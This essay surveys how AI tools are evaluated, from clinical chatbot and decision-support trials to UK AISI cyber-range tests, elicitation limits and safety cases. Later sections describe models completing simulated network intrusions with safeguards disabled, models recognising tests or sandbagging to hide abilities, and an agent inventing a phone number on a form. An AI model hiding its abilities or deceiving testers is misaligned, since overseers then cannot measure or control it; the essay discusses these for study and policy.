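A team led by the Oxford Internet Institute compared chatbots working alone with people using them. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026) reports that when the researchers tested three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) without human users, the models identified the conditions in 94.9 per cent of cases and the right course of action, such as calling an ambulance, in 56.3 per cent.

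The researchers then gave the scenarios to 1,298 people in Britain. They randomly assigned each person to one of the three chatbots or to a control group, whose members could search the internet or use whatever else they normally would. People with a chatbot identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2 per cent. They did no better than the control group. A developer who published only the 94.9 per cent figure would have badly misled readers about how much the chatbots help.

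Bean, Rocher and colleagues (2026), in *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, gave three reasons for the gap:

- People often didn't know what information the chatbot needed.
- Small changes in wording led to very different answers.
- The chatbots mixed good advice with bad, and people couldn't tell which was which.

Two participants described the same bleed on the brain. One mentioned "the worst headache ever" and got the correct advice to go to hospital. The other called the headache "terrible", and the chatbot advised lying down in a dark room. Some people also ignored or misunderstood good advice, according to AFP's *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds* (2026).

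The participants were acting out scenarios, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or take the advice more seriously. The three models are also old, and newer ones may ask better questions. The results are therefore a poor guide to how people would do with today's chatbots, but they show that a model's score when tested alone can be a bad predictor of how well people decide with its help. Researchers have used the same comparison to study whether models help people with harmful tasks.

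### A safety net for clinicians in Kenya

Penda Health runs a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year of supervised practice. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes in the background. A green light means the model found no problem, a yellow light offers optional advice, and a red light requires the clinician to read a warning before going on.

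*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 patient visits to clinicians with and without an AI support tool. Independent doctors who reviewed the notes found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors in the group with AI. In follow-up calls, 3.8 per cent of that group's patients said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI. The reviewers judged care from written notes, so if the tool prompted clinicians to write fuller notes, the ratings may have improved more than the care did.

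How Penda introduced the tool mattered a good deal. In an earlier version, clinicians had to click a button for advice, and they used it in only about 60 per cent of visits. In testing, the automatic version gave too many red warnings about gaps in patients' histories, so staff relaxed the threshold to keep clinicians from ignoring the warnings. The effect on errors grew after Penda actively encouraged clinicians to use the tool. A hospital that bought access to GPT-4o and skipped this work might see much less improvement.

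*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that a second team ran in 16 of Penda's clinics between April and July 2025. The team randomised 103 clinical officers, who saw 9,691 patients. The control group used the same record system with the AI switched off, according to ReachMD, a medical news service. Randomising patients instead of clinicians could have weakened the comparison. Clinicians in the earlier study had learned over time to avoid triggering red warnings, so an officer who had the tool for only some patients might have applied its lessons to the others.

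The trial's main endpoint was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It occurred in 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinicians had AI and 2.0 per cent of the rest, which is not a significant difference. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that the quality of clinicians' decisions and notes improved. The trial therefore supports the claim that the tool is useful but does not show that it benefits patients.

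But it doesn't prove that the tool had no benefit. Only about 2 in 100 patients in the control group had a treatment failure, so there was little room for improvement. Suppose the tool reduced failures by a tenth, from 2.0 to 1.8 per cent. By the usual formula, investigators would need about 73,000 patients in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and more because each clinician treats many patients. epocrates, a reference service for doctors, reports that detecting modest gains in such a setting would take more than 100,000 patients.

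A clinician named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that she would have sent a sick child home if AI Consult had not been checking her work. A specialist later confirmed the diagnosis. Cases like this may well be real but too rare to change the average over 14 days. Her story also doesn't show how often the tool leads clinicians to order unnecessary tests or referrals.

### Programmers who misjudged the effect

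All the clinicians with AI Consult who answered Korom and colleagues' survey said the tool improved the care they gave. A trial outside medicine shows why researchers can't rely on such opinions. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* in July 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks where AI was allowed, although they had expected it to reduce their time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had reduced it by 20 per cent.

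The result applied to a few experts working on large, familiar projects with the tools of early 2025. METR began a larger experiment later that year and published an update in February 2026. Programmers from the original trial now seemed to take about 18 per cent less time with AI, although the confidence interval ran from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The estimate for newly recruited programmers was 4 per cent less time, and its interval also included no effect.

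METR considered the new figures unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back tasks they did not want to do unaided. The tasks where AI helped most were probably among those missing, so AI may have saved more time than the figures showed. METR thought AI was probably speeding programmers up more in early 2026 than a year before. Randomised trials of a tool can become hard to run once it is popular, because few people are willing to go without it.

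### How rare such evidence is

Trials like these are unusual even for products that the FDA has authorised. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) searched for trials of all 1,357 AI devices that the agency had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025, and could link only 34 to registered prospective trials. Twelve of these had published, peer-reviewed results. For 28 of the 34, the main endpoint was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure. Only three trials measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or quality of life. Industry led 32 of the trials.

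Most AI devices reach the US market through the FDA's 510(k) pathway. The maker has to show that a device is *substantially equivalent* to one already on sale, which usually doesn't require a prospective trial. The older device may never have gone through one either. Abulibdeh and colleagues found registered trials for three of the 1,059 radiology devices. Similarly, in an earlier group of 691 devices, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* lists only six whose makers reported a randomised trial.

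The figure of three is probably too low. Abulibdeh and colleagues found registered trials through the FDA's device summaries, some of which they could not read in full. They did not search systematically for unregistered studies, so they might have missed a trial that a university ran after a device went on sale. *FDA-Cleared AI Faces an Evidence Gap* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) points out that the low count doesn't mean the other devices are unsafe or ineffective. Some of them may not need a trial of patient outcomes. For software that only measures the size of a heart chamber, a good test of accuracy might be enough.

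Some evidence links recalls of AI devices to a lack of clinical testing. A 2025 study in JAMA Health Forum examined 950 FDA-authorised AI devices. Abulibdeh and colleagues report that about 6 per cent were associated with recalls, and that nearly half of the recalls came within a year of clearance. *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* (Tobey, Carr and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the recalled devices from publicly traded companies had never been clinically tested. This is only an association, because a company that skips clinical testing may also be careless in other ways, and a trial might not have revealed the faults.

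### Cost and delay

Some developers object, with some reason, that trials cost too much and keep useful tools from patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that associates each hour's delay in treating sepsis with a 4 per cent increase in deaths, so withholding a good alert for two years could lead to more deaths. Abulibdeh and colleagues describe start-ups whose investors care more about FDA clearance than about proof of benefit, and insurers who pay for cleared devices regardless of the evidence. A company may also have replaced its software by the time a trial ends.

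But a trial need not delay a tool much. Penda's investigators enrolled nearly 10,000 patients in 12 weeks by switching the AI on for half of the clinicians. The Swedish trial ran within an existing screening programme. A hospital that can't train all its staff at once could decide by lottery who gets a new tool first, and compare the groups until everyone has it. Silent running, in which clinicians don't see the tool's output, is simpler still. Before anyone relied on alerts from Epic's first model, hospitals could have run it silently to learn how often it missed sepsis.

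Abulibdeh and colleagues propose collecting evidence in three stages. Before clearance, makers would test a device on varied past data. Around the time of clearance, they would run a prospective study with at least 500 people. After clearance, they would run a trial with at least 2,000 people that measured patients' outcomes, so the largest trial would not delay sales. But a fixed minimum of 2,000 is hard to justify because the number needed depends on how common the outcome is. A trial of that size at Penda would have had almost no chance of detecting a modest benefit.

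Sepsis would be easier to study because deaths are much more common. If 10 per cent of patients with sepsis die, detecting a fall to 9 per cent would require about 13,500 patients in each group, less than a fifth of the number needed for a clinic like Penda's. Epic reports that 731 hospitals use the second version of its model, and together they could recruit that many.

For minor illnesses, proving a benefit may cost more than the answer is worth. Investigators could then measure decisions instead, such as whether clinicians prescribed the right drug. That would be reasonable where earlier research has shown that the better decision helps patients. Without such research, a clinic that bought the tool would be assuming that it helps patients.

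## What a dangerous-capability evaluation measures

The trials at Penda's clinics measured how clinicians usually did with an AI tool. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures *capability*, the most a model can do when testers make their best effort to bring it out. Capability differs from three other properties:

- *Reliability* is how often the model succeeds when it tries.
- *Propensity* is what the model tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it would attack a network without being told to.
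- *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity, as in Khlaaf's method.

Suppose a model breaks into a practice copy of the clinic's network in 3 out of 10 attempts. It has the capability, and its reliability in that setting is roughly 30 per cent. Its propensity to attack could still be low if it attacks networks only when told to. The risk to the clinic depends on facts outside the test, such as how many criminals can access the model and whether the clinic's staff would notice an intruder.

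A clinic would reject a symptom checker that failed 7 times out of 10, but a model that failed as often at breaking into the clinic's records would still be a threat, because an attacker can ignore the failures and needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 0.3, five attempts give an 83 per cent chance. Even a model that succeeds on average once in fifty attempts has an 87 per cent chance of at least one success in a hundred.

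The formula overstates an attacker's chances when failing makes it harder to try again. A failed break-in might alert the clinic, which could fix the flaw before the next attempt. Someone trying to grow a dangerous virus might spend weeks and scarce materials on each try. Reliability matters to these attackers too, but much less to those who can retry easily and unnoticed.

### From a threat to a decision

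Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, describe how developers evaluate a model that already exists. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley non-profit that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI. Applied to the clinic, and with a few of the stages split up, the procedure might run as follows:

1. *Threat model.* Evaluators describe who might cause harm and how. Here, a criminal with little training pays for a model and uses it to steal patients' records.
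2. *Hard steps.* They work out what stops such people today. Almost anyone can send a receptionist a fake email, but few people can get from her computer to the server that holds the records.
3. *Proxy tasks.* They design safe tasks that need the same skills as the hard steps, such as breaking into a practice network.
4. *Elicitation.* They give the model hacking tools, good instructions, plenty of computing time and repeated attempts. They may also use a version without safety training, or train the model further on the task.
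5. *Score.* They count how often the model succeeds, or how far it gets.
6. *Comparison.* They compare the score with a capability threshold, ideally one that the developer fixed beforehand.
7. *Decision.* If the model is over the threshold, the developer strengthens its safeguards, withholds the model or stops training it.

Proxy tasks can be far removed from the harm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that often tests models before their release, asks them questions about biology and chemistry. Specialists scored 38 per cent on the biology questions and 48 per cent on the chemistry questions. Models have since far surpassed specialists in biology, with chemistry catching up. But AISI thinks a model needs much more than knowledge to help in a laboratory as well as a researcher could, so it also tests whether models can write protocols and troubleshoot experiments. Uplift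 trials, which randomly assign people to work with or without a model, come closer still to the harm.

At the last stage, testers examine the safeguards separately from the capability. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that when the company tested attempts to trick its models into helping with cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could be equally skilled at hacking whether or not it refuses. An attacker can reword a refused request and try again, so the remaining 8.5 per cent matters for the same reason as a low success rate in hacking.

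### A simulated attack on a company network

AISI has published several rounds of results from tests on simulated networks, which it calls *cyber ranges*. It also runs simpler tests called *capture-the-flag* challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden data. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 per cent of the expert-level challenges. No model could complete any of them before April 2025. Each challenge tests a few skills in isolation, but a real attacker has to combine many.

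AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network. A full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network and must steal data from a protected internal database. To do this, it has to find weak machines, steal passwords, move between computers and work out how unfamiliar programs function. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that the steps fall into nine milestones and that the model uses a simple program to run commands on Kali Linux, an operating system equipped with hacking tools. Testers let each attempt use up to 100 million *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

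Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, and it did so in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. An attacker would care more about the three complete runs than about the average. The partial runs could still matter, because a skilled person might help the model past the step where it got stuck.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It also covers a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on the computers that control industrial equipment. By December 2026 AISI had built a harder range, Zero Energy, and tested three more models on it.

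| Reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | None |
| April | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
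| December | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Every completed run |

The Last Ones is easier than many real targets. It has no staff watching for intruders and no defensive software, and a model is not penalised for actions that would set off alarms. Its designers also planted the weaknesses that make the attack possible. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, argues that tests now need active defenders because the simpler settings have become too easy for models. Such tests cost much more, and their results depend on how good the defenders are.

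Zero Energy fills some of these gaps. It simulates a company that does sensitive research, with separate sections for office work, management and research, and software that protects individual machines. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Zero Energy's designers did not deliberately leave a way in. The models had to recover a scrambled form of the password for the research section's main administrator account. They designed experiments, built their own tools and found attack paths that AISI had not planned. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that Zero Energy took five months to build and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

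Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives median times and costs of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post reports just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which may be the model's fastest run. At these prices an attacker could afford many attempts.

AISI disabled the models' safeguards against carrying out cyberattacks, so the results show what the models can do, not what a paying customer could get them to do. Zero Energy had no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked recent security updates. A mistake in the router's settings let the models pose as computers inside the network, so they didn't have to break into the outer machines first.

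AISI described its results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools or a bigger budget could improve them. The results are a floor for the models' ability in this network, but not for their chances against a defended company, where staff might interrupt the attack. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

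### When a model fails the test

A success proves that the model can do the task in that setting, but a failure is harder to interpret, partly because it may be due to chance. A model that succeeds on average once in ten attempts has a 35 per cent chance of failing ten times in a row.

Weak elicitation can hide much larger abilities. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give an example from that year in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of programming flaw. When researchers on another project gave the same model better tools and a better way of working, it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

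Token limits still affect results with newer models. In its set of shorter cyber tasks, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. When AISI removed the limit, the model solved the sixth every time too. AISI acknowledges that the limit understates what models can do. A tester who has only a few days with a model may also underestimate it, because criminals may have months to find methods that work.

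The model version also matters. The newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and the older version in 3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Cooling Tower gives better evidence of improvement, since the newer version finished it three times and the older version never did.

A model may also fail a proxy task for reasons unrelated to the danger. The older Mythos Preview got stuck in the parts of Cooling Tower that involve ordinary office computers, so its failure was little evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment. A failure is reassuring only if the real attack requires success at the proxy task. Otherwise, a model that fails the test could still do the harm by another route. The router mistake in Zero Energy shows how easily even careful designers can overlook such a route.

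Tests can also become too easy. The newer models solved nearly all of AISI's longest short-form tasks, so AISI could no longer tell how much harder a task they could solve. Such a test is called *saturated*. It can't rule out a dangerous capability. It also can't prove one, because the real attack may be much harder than the proxy.

A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. Anthropic, OpenAI and the research group Apollo have documented it across several generations of models. A model might also *sandbag*, meaning fail on purpose to hide what it can do. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue that evaluation awareness mainly threatens tests of alignment, because a model that completes a difficult task has the ability whether or not it knew it was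 being tested. This is right about successes, but testers could mistake a deliberate failure for a lack of ability.

### What such tests can establish

Barnett and Thiergart conclude from problems like these that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound. Like Shevlane and colleagues, they distinguish misuse by a person from harm by a misaligned model. To assess misuse, evaluators only have to be better than the likely attacker at bringing out the model's abilities. They might manage this against amateurs, especially if they can train the model further and the public can't, but they would have much more trouble against a government's hackers. They also lose their advantage if someone steals the model or the developer publishes its *weights*, the numbers that make it work, because attackers can then modify it too. In 2025, AISI found that models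 with published weights were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in its tests, and it has since measured smaller gaps.

If a misaligned model might act by itself, evaluators would have to find everything it could do, including things that no person knows how to elicit. They could train the model on known security flaws to expose sandbagging, but not on kinds of flaw that nobody has discovered. They would also have to learn what the model tends to do. One method is to put it in a situation where it seems able to do harm unnoticed. If it tries to do harm, the testers have found a problem, but a model that behaves well may have recognised the test.

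Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that tests of today's models can give warning about future ones. Developers look for *precursor* capabilities, simpler skills they expect to see before the dangerous ones, and hope for enough time between the two to prepare. This fails if the dangerous skill follows too soon, appears together with its precursor or doesn't depend on it. The Zero Energy results partly support this worry, because scores on that range gave no gradual warning. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, and GPT-6 Astra then succeeded in every completed run. The earlier ranges did give some warning, because AISI had reported rapid progress since April.

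The claim that failures "do not provide strong evidence" of a missing capability seems too sweeping. AISI gave all three models the same goal in Zero Energy, and two reached it. Sol's failures are good evidence that it is worse at this kind of attack than its successors. They don't prove that Sol would fail with better tools or a human partner, but the owner of a company network could still reasonably worry less about Sol. How reassuring a failure is depends on how hard the testers tried and who the likely attacker is.

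*Declare and Justify*, by Barnett and Thiergart, proposes that developers who use evaluations to argue that a model is safe should have to publish their assumptions. Developers would explain why they think they have considered every important threat, chosen valid proxy tasks and brought out the model's full ability. Outside experts would review the explanation, and development of a high-risk system would stop unless they found the assumptions very likely to be true. Barnett and Thiergart say that nobody can yet justify several of the assumptions about models that act by themselves, so a regulator who applied the rule strictly would probably halt the most advanced work. They might welcome a halt, but it makes the proposal more drastic than a disclosure rule.

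### Disputes over company reports

Critics have complained that the largest AI developers publish test results without explaining why the results show that a model is safe. In 2025 OpenAI reported that its o3 model matched or beat experts on most of its tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, yet placed the model below its threshold for high risk. It didn't say what score would have put the model above the threshold. Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests in this area but gave no human scores for comparison.

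The critics also thought that companies did too little to draw out their models' capabilities. Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from one of its models on a group of AI research tasks, while METR had got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic cautioned that the two sets of scores were not directly comparable. DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, based on one attempt. When it later counted several attempts, the score rose to about 0.72.

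One reply is that thresholds should be very high, because test tasks require little of the memory and learning that long real projects demand. A model could then do well on the test and be of little use to a criminal. This argument was reasonable in 2025, but it is weaker for cyberattacks now that models have worked on Zero Energy for 15 to 40 hours without help. Even if the argument holds, developers should state their thresholds, since a company that considers its tests too easy can still publish the score that would worry it. Later decisions in which companies said they could not rule out a capability partly avoid the problem, because they no longer rely on a model failing a test to show that it is safe.

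### Open-world evaluations

As models approach the top scores on standard tests, some researchers have turned to what Kapoor and colleagues call *open-world evaluations*. In these, researchers give a model one long, messy task, usually in a real setting, and study in detail how the model approaches it. People may help the model past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a website's check that its visitor is human.

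For their first such evaluation, Kapoor and colleagues asked a system based on Claude Opus 4.6 to make a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The system wrote and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The exercise cost about $1,000. Writing and submitting the app cost $25, and most of the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied.

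People stepped in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or technical faults and once because the system had lost track of login details it already had. The records also show that the system made up a phone number to fill in Apple's form, which a simple pass or fail would have hidden. The published app had a sound switch that did nothing. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple their results four weeks before publishing, because others might use the same method to flood the store with spam.

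Kapoor and colleagues say such evaluations aim to find the upper bound of what a system can achieve, meaning the best result that testers can get. In Barnett and Thiergart's terms, that result is still a lower bound, since someone else might get a better one.

Open-world evaluations and domain validation both take place in real settings, but they measure different things. One published app shows that a system can get through Apple's review, but not how often it would succeed or whether customers would be satisfied. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that open-world evaluations are hard to repeat and can't rank models fairly, and warn that human help can make a system look more independent than it was. They therefore ask testers to record every intervention, report costs and publish the system's records for others to check.

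Testers can't extend the method to every danger, because nobody may attack a working hospital to see whether a model can do it. But they can work with owners who agree to have their own systems attacked, as companies already do when they hire security specialists to look for weaknesses. AISI plans to track how well AI does this work on real systems.

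## Proof of benefit and exclusion of hazard

Tests of either kind often leave doubt, and someone has to decide what happens in the meantime. In court, the side that bears the *burden of proof* loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Statisticians build a similar rule into a test by starting from a *null hypothesis*, a presumption that stands unless the data are strong enough to reject it.

Testers who want to prove that a tool has a benefit presume that it has none until the data show one, but to exclude a hazard, they should presume that the hazard exists until the data show that it is below some limit. Suppose *d* is the change in clinicians' error rate when they start using an AI tool, and *L* is the largest acceptable increase.

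| Test | Presumption | What the data must show |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | *d* ≥ 0 (the tool removes no errors) | *d* < 0 |
| Hazard exclusion | *d* ≥ *L* (the tool adds at least *L*) | *d* < *L* |

A trial of the first kind is a *superiority* trial. The second has the same form as a non-inferiority trial, such as the Swedish mammography study, with *L* as the margin. Drug regulators use that design mainly to judge whether a medicine works. The FDA's guidance *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016) covers proving effectiveness and makes no recommendations about using the design to evaluate safety. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) does include the "non-inferiority of risk profiles" in the scope of a draft guideline.

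### One trial and four verdicts

Suppose a chain of clinics tests an AI tool that checks prescriptions. Clinicians make a serious error with 80 of the 800 patients in the control group and 88 of the 800 in the AI group. The error rate is 1 percentage point higher in the AI group, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2 to +4 percentage points. What the clinics should do next depends on the rule they follow.

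| Rule | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Use the tool unless someone proves that it adds errors | The interval includes 0, so the clinics may use it |
| Use it only if the maker proves that it removes errors | The interval includes 0, so they may not |
| Use it only if the maker excludes an increase of 2 points or more | The interval extends past 2, so they may not |
| Use it only if the maker excludes an increase of 5 points or more | The whole interval is below 5, so they may |

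The trial neither proves harm nor excludes it. The tool's maker could truthfully report "no significant increase in errors" even though the tool might add 4 errors per 100 patients.

The choice of presumption also determines which mistake investigators guard against more. A *false positive* means rejecting a presumption that is true, and a *false negative* means keeping one that is false. By convention, investigators hold false positives to 5 per cent or less but accept false negatives 10 or 20 per cent of the time. A hazard-exclusion test presumes that the tool is dangerous, so clearing a dangerous tool is a false positive and should seldom happen. If investigators instead presume that the tool is harmless, missing a real harm is a false negative. With 800 patients in each group, they would miss a true increase of 2 points about three times in four.

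The burden of proof also affects the maker's incentives. If a tool stays in use until someone proves harm, its maker gains from a small trial, because a wide interval will nearly always include zero. If the maker has to exclude the harm, a small trial will probably fail, so the maker has a reason to pay for a larger one. If the estimate were 1 extra error per 100, the interval would narrow to between 0 and 2 at about 7,200 patients per group. A slightly larger trial would prove both that the tool adds errors and that it adds fewer than 2 per 100. A tool can therefore be worse than nothing and still pass a hazard-exclusion test, so a clinic would want proof of benefit as well.

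### The case for proof of benefit

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, argued that governments, journalists and even critics of AI too readily assume that AI products work. A product has benefits to weigh against its drawbacks only if it works, and they concluded that a product that doesn't work does not deserve a place on the market.

"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" sorts 283 reported AI failures from 2012 to 2021 into four groups. Some products attempted the impossible, such as inferring from a face whether someone is a criminal. Others had engineering faults, failed in conditions their makers had not planned for, or could not do what the sales material promised. One example is Amazon's face recognition service, Rekognition. The American Civil Liberties Union used the default setting to compare photographs of members of Congress with a database of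 mugshots, and the service wrongly matched 28 members. Amazon replied that police should require a confidence of 95 or 99 per cent before accepting a match. But it had promoted the service with thresholds of 80 or 85 per cent, and at least one police customer did not know to change the setting.

These cases come from a database of reported incidents and controversies, so they show how AI products fail but not what share fail. The evidence on sepsis alerts and symptom chatbots is a better reason not to presume that a product works. Putting the burden of proof on the seller is also fair, because the seller makes the claim, profits from it and usually has the data.

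Raji and colleagues applied the argument to worries about dangerous capabilities. They called fears of losing control of a highly intelligent AI "extremely premature" and pointed out that an AI has to work before it can work too well. This was more persuasive in 2022, before models had taken over AISI's hardest simulated network. We also can't infer much about whether a frontier model can hack from a program that gives a tenant a false arrest record.

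US law already supports part of the demand for proof of benefit. Raji and colleagues explain that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against misleading claims about a product without showing that the seller meant to deceive. A claim can be stated in an advertisement or implied by the product's design. Sellers also generally make an implied promise that their goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. But these rules mostly apply after a sale, whereas the demand is for proof before it.

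### Who sets the limit

Someone must choose *L* before a hazard-exclusion test can begin. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accuse AI companies of choosing it themselves and tolerating more risk than safety engineers would accept. Both work at the AI Now Institute, and their paper is mainly about military uses of AI.

They contrast the companies with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped to found formal risk analysis during the Cold War. Starr thought that in a democracy engineers should only estimate risks, and society's decision-makers should choose how much risk to accept. For nuclear power, he recommended a limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers also grade safety equipment by *safety integrity level*, based on how often it fails when needed. An emergency shut-off valve may fail 1 to 10 per cent of the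 time at level 1, but at most once in 10,000 times at level 4.

Khlaaf and Myers West write that AI developers have published nothing comparable. The companies promise that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" without saying what counts as one or how probable it may be. Khlaaf and Myers West also object that Google DeepMind's framework derives a safety target from the safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough. In other industries, the target comes first and the safety case must show that the system meets it.

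Their evidence supports a weaker conclusion than the one they draw. They show that companies have not stated a numerical limit, but without a number they can't show that the limit is looser than an engineer's. Test results are also hard to convert into levels. The 8.5 per cent of trick requests that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did not refuse would correspond to level 1, but testers chose those requests because they were hard to refuse, and refusals are only one of several safeguards. Still, a company that keeps its limit vague can decide after the test whether the model has passed, and that alone is a good reason to demand a number.

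Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as the standard for AI in defence, because AI systems fail differently and less predictably than people. A non-inferiority trial against human operators would therefore not satisfy them. The comparison with radiologists is easier to defend in breast screening, because the alternative to the AI is a radiologist.

### Safety cases and the presumption of danger

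The literature on safety cases puts the burden on the developer. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, start from the assumption that a system is unsafe unless its developer argues convincingly otherwise. The developer has to supply four things:

- a *scope*, meaning the system, its safeguards and who can use it
- an *objective*, such as a limit on risk
- an *argument* that the system meets the objective
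- *evidence* for each step of the argument

In their illustration, the limit is a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The developer then argues that the model could not do such harm even if it tried. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) had listed this argument from inability as one of four kinds that a developer might make. To support it, the developer would have experts set "red lines" for each dangerous capability and show through tests that the model has not crossed them. The developer would also leave a margin for a year of improvements in tools and prompting, and write a new safety case once the margin ran out.

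For a model that has crossed a red line, the developer would have to argue that its safeguards work or that the model won't use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably for much more dangerous systems. They also report little empirical evidence that safety cases make any industry safer, although most practitioners consider them effective.

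British nuclear regulators formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and some specialists think AI researchers have adopted the term without following the method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, complain that safety cases for AI tend to call a system safe because its developer tested it before release and found nothing wrong. They argue that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design to reduce the chance of harm, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". They want a safety case to begin before training and continue until the developer retires the model. It would cover, for example, whether to change the training data or methods to limit what a model learns about weapons.

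A developer who declares a model safe because tests found nothing wrong has treated safety as the null hypothesis and failed to reject it. Feakins and colleagues are right that this excludes no hazard. Their remedy may work less well for AI than for aircraft, because AI developers can't yet predict which abilities a training decision will produce the way engineers can calculate how much load a wing will bear. Records of careful training would strengthen a safety case, but the developer would still depend heavily on tests of the finished model.

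### Decisions made under doubt

Two developers have strengthened safeguards because they could not rule out a hazard. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections stricter than any it had used before. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

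Anthropic's policy put the burden of proof on the company, which had to apply the stricter protections if a model reached the threshold or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was sufficiently far below it. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had been far enough below the threshold. Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the proxy tasks, and some outside testers said it behaved unlike any model they had tested. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company had not determined whether the model needed the protections but "could not rule out the need". The company did rule out the need for the next level, ASL-4.

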